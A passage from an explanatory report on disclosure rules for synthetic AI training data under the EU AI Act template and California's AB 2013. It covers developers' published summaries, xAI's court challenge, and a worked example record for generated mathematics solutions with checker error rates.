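For the last item, the provider must describe the other model's training data in general terms, but only if the provider knows what the data were and the description is needed to protect people's legal rights or prevent evasion of the other sections.

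The section applies to training directly on another model's outputs, including distillation and AI feedback. It excludes "the use of AI models to clean or enrich data", and the Commission gives writing text descriptions of images as an example. The section would therefore not cover the detailed captions that Betker and colleagues generated for training image models. Rewritten web pages are harder to classify, because the new model trains on another model's words, but a provider might argue that the rewriting only cleaned or enriched the original pages.

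Providers report the total amount of text in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They don't have to break this down by source, so they would report the same range for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens of human writing and one trained on 2 trillion generated tokens.

California's AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists 12 topics for the summary, the last of which is whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". Developers can choose whether to explain the "functional need or desired purpose" of such data. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*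 (2025) shows that a 2025 amendment left this item unchanged.

The law defines synthetic data generation as "a process in which seed data are used to create artificial data" that share some statistical characteristics with the seed data. This definition fits a synthetic survey file well, but it fits less well when a model generates data by playing games against itself, because those games may have no seed data.

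| Information about generated data | AI Act template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer used any | Required | Required |
| Name of the generator | Required if on the market | Not specified |
| Purpose | Not required | Optional |
| Amount | Only within the total for all sources | Only within the figures for datasets, which may be ranges |
| Filters | Only measures against illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or modified datasets |
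| Checker's error rate | Not required | Not specified |
| Earlier generations of models | Partly, through links to other summaries | Not specified |
| Tests on real data, and uses ruled out | Not required | Not specified |

Both laws focus mainly on where data came from. The Commission wants to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so the template requires far more detail about scraped websites than about generated text. Readers couldn't tell from a complete answer under either law whether the generated data were good.

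The AI Act's duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, which oversees it for the Commission, was due to begin enforcing it a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty took effect.

AB 2013 remains in force while xAI, the developer of Grok, challenges it in court. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a federal judge refused in March 2026 to block enforcement against the company. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

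### What developers have published

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries that followed the EU template and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored four summaries from other developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. In the part covering synthetic and other data, Phi-4's document scored 9% for transparency, the summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 60%, and the other three scored 100%. SmolLM3 lost points partly because Hugging Face had listed generators that were on the market in the field meant for generators that were not. These scores measure how well developers completed the template, so a summary can score 100% without mentioning filters or tests.

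OpenAI has since published several summaries. One for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, four days before enforcement was due to begin. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in September, states that the model is not a modification or fine-tuned version of an earlier one. That answer concerns the model's weights. A model trained from scratch can still learn from text an earlier model wrote, which is why the template covers synthetic data separately.

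The disclosures under California's law are brief. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers the company's systems together and says, "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) says that some of the company's own datasets come from "synthetic distilled data". The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures both list synthetic data as a general category and name no specific datasets.

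A single sentence on synthetic data seems to be enough, because the law requires developers to disclose only whether they used it. Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic and its peers aren't taking the law seriously, which may be a fair criticism of their answers on other topics.

### A record for generated mathematics solutions

Suppose a developer takes 20,000 textbook problems and has a model attempt each one eight times. A checker keeps the solutions whose final answer matches the textbook's. The record below uses invented figures. Its last column shows whether each field comes from the agencies' practice or was added for training.

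| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Synthetic mathematics solutions, version 1.2 | Agencies |
| Real source | n = 20,000 problems with final answers, written by people, from licensed textbooks | Agencies |
| Real and generated parts | Problems and textbook answers are real; worked solutions are generated | Agencies |
| Generator | Model A, version 3, with fixed weights; sampling settings and seeds attached | Agencies |
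| Number of records and generators | k = 160,000 attempts, all from one trained model (m = 1) | Agencies |
| Prompts | Full text of three prompts, with the number of attempts for each | Training |
| Generation number | At least 2 | Training |
| Filter | Kept 90,000 solutions, covering 14,000 problems | Training |
| Checker's errors | Experts found faulty reasoning in 24 of 400 kept solutions, and none in 20 of 200 rejected ones | Training |
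| Source of added information | Textbook answers, and the generator's earlier training | Training |
| Matches with other data | Before generation, removed 310 problems that also appear in named tests | Agencies, adapted |
| Variance rule | None for error from the generator; for other error, treat all solutions to a problem as one group | Agencies |
| Tests on real cases | Score rose from 61% to 66% on 1,000 exam questions and fell from 12% to 11% on 500 proofs | Agencies |
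| Uses ruled out | Estimating how hard the problems are; measuring a model's accuracy; teaching proof writing | Agencies |

Some of the agencies' documentation fields need a new purpose when applied to training data. The UK Data Service asks data creators how they confirmed that no synthetic record matches a real one, mainly to protect privacy. Here the developer checks for matches with test questions, because a model trained on a question may answer it correctly without having become better at mathematics.

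The generation number is the number of models in the longest known chain between human writing and the data. Model A trained partly on solutions from an older model, which had trained on web text, so the chain has two models. The entry includes "at least" because some of that web text may also have been generated. The number doesn't show how much real data each model was trained on, so the developer should add that where possible.

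Experts found faults in 24 of 400 kept solutions, so about 6% of the kept file, or 5,400 solutions, is wrong. They also found that 20 of 200 rejected solutions were sound, which suggests that the checker discarded about 7,000 sound solutions, perhaps because the model wrote 0.5 where the textbook had ½. Together, these figures imply that the model produced about 91,600 sound solutions and 68,400 faulty ones, and that the checker accepted about 92% of the sound solutions and 8% of the faulty ones.

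Someone training on this file needs the 6%, while someone using the checker on other problems needs the 92% and the 8%. If the generator solves only a tenth of those other problems correctly and the checker performs as before, about 43% of the kept solutions will be wrong. A record that gave only "error rate: 6%" would badly mislead anyone using the checker this way.

### Cost, secrecy and untraceable text

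Software can log most of the fields above as it generates the data, including the prompts, settings and number of records removed. Developers' objection that detailed records are expensive applies more to expert checking, which takes 100 hours for 600 solutions at ten minutes each. A developer could check only 100 of the kept solutions, but the 6% figure would then have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

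Reconstructing a record years later can be much harder, so the Commission lets providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 leave gaps if finding the information would be a disproportionate burden, as long as they identify and justify the gaps. Good records also help the developer. The UK government's *AI Insights* (2025) advises teams to document synthetic datasets and track their versions so that they can evaluate or recreate them later.

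xAI's lawsuit objects mainly to the loss of secrecy. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company describes its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law asks for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief argues that people need this information to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

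The objection is stronger for some fields than for others. Prompts and the exact mixture of data could help a competitor copy a method. A checker's error rate, the results of tests on real cases and a list of unsuitable uses reveal much less about how to make the data. A developer could publish those and show the rest to an auditor or a customer under a confidentiality agreement. The agencies also keep some details secret, but the Census Bureau lets users check their results against the real data. A developer who withholds the method could similarly let outsiders test a sample of the output.

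Developers also say they can't trace everything in their training data. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) makes this argument against a different California bill, which would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on, and says the necessary information often doesn't exist. *Recommendations on the Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (De Wilde, Arora and colleagues, 2024) similarly warns that as more generated text appears online, it will become harder to tell that text from human writing and to find where a bias came from.

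This is a good reason not to demand a full history of every web page. It doesn't excuse missing records for data that a developer generated or commissioned. For web text, the developer can record when it collected the pages and estimate how many a model wrote. Suppose a detector flags 12% of the pages. On pages from before generated text was common, it wrongly flags 4%, and on known generated pages it catches 70%. The estimated share of generated pages is then

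(0.12 − 0.04) / (0.70 − 0.04) ≈ 12%

If the detector catches only half of the generated pages on the web, because unfamiliar models wrote many of them, the estimate rises to 17%. The developer can record both figures with the assumptions behind them, and mark the origin of each page as unknown.
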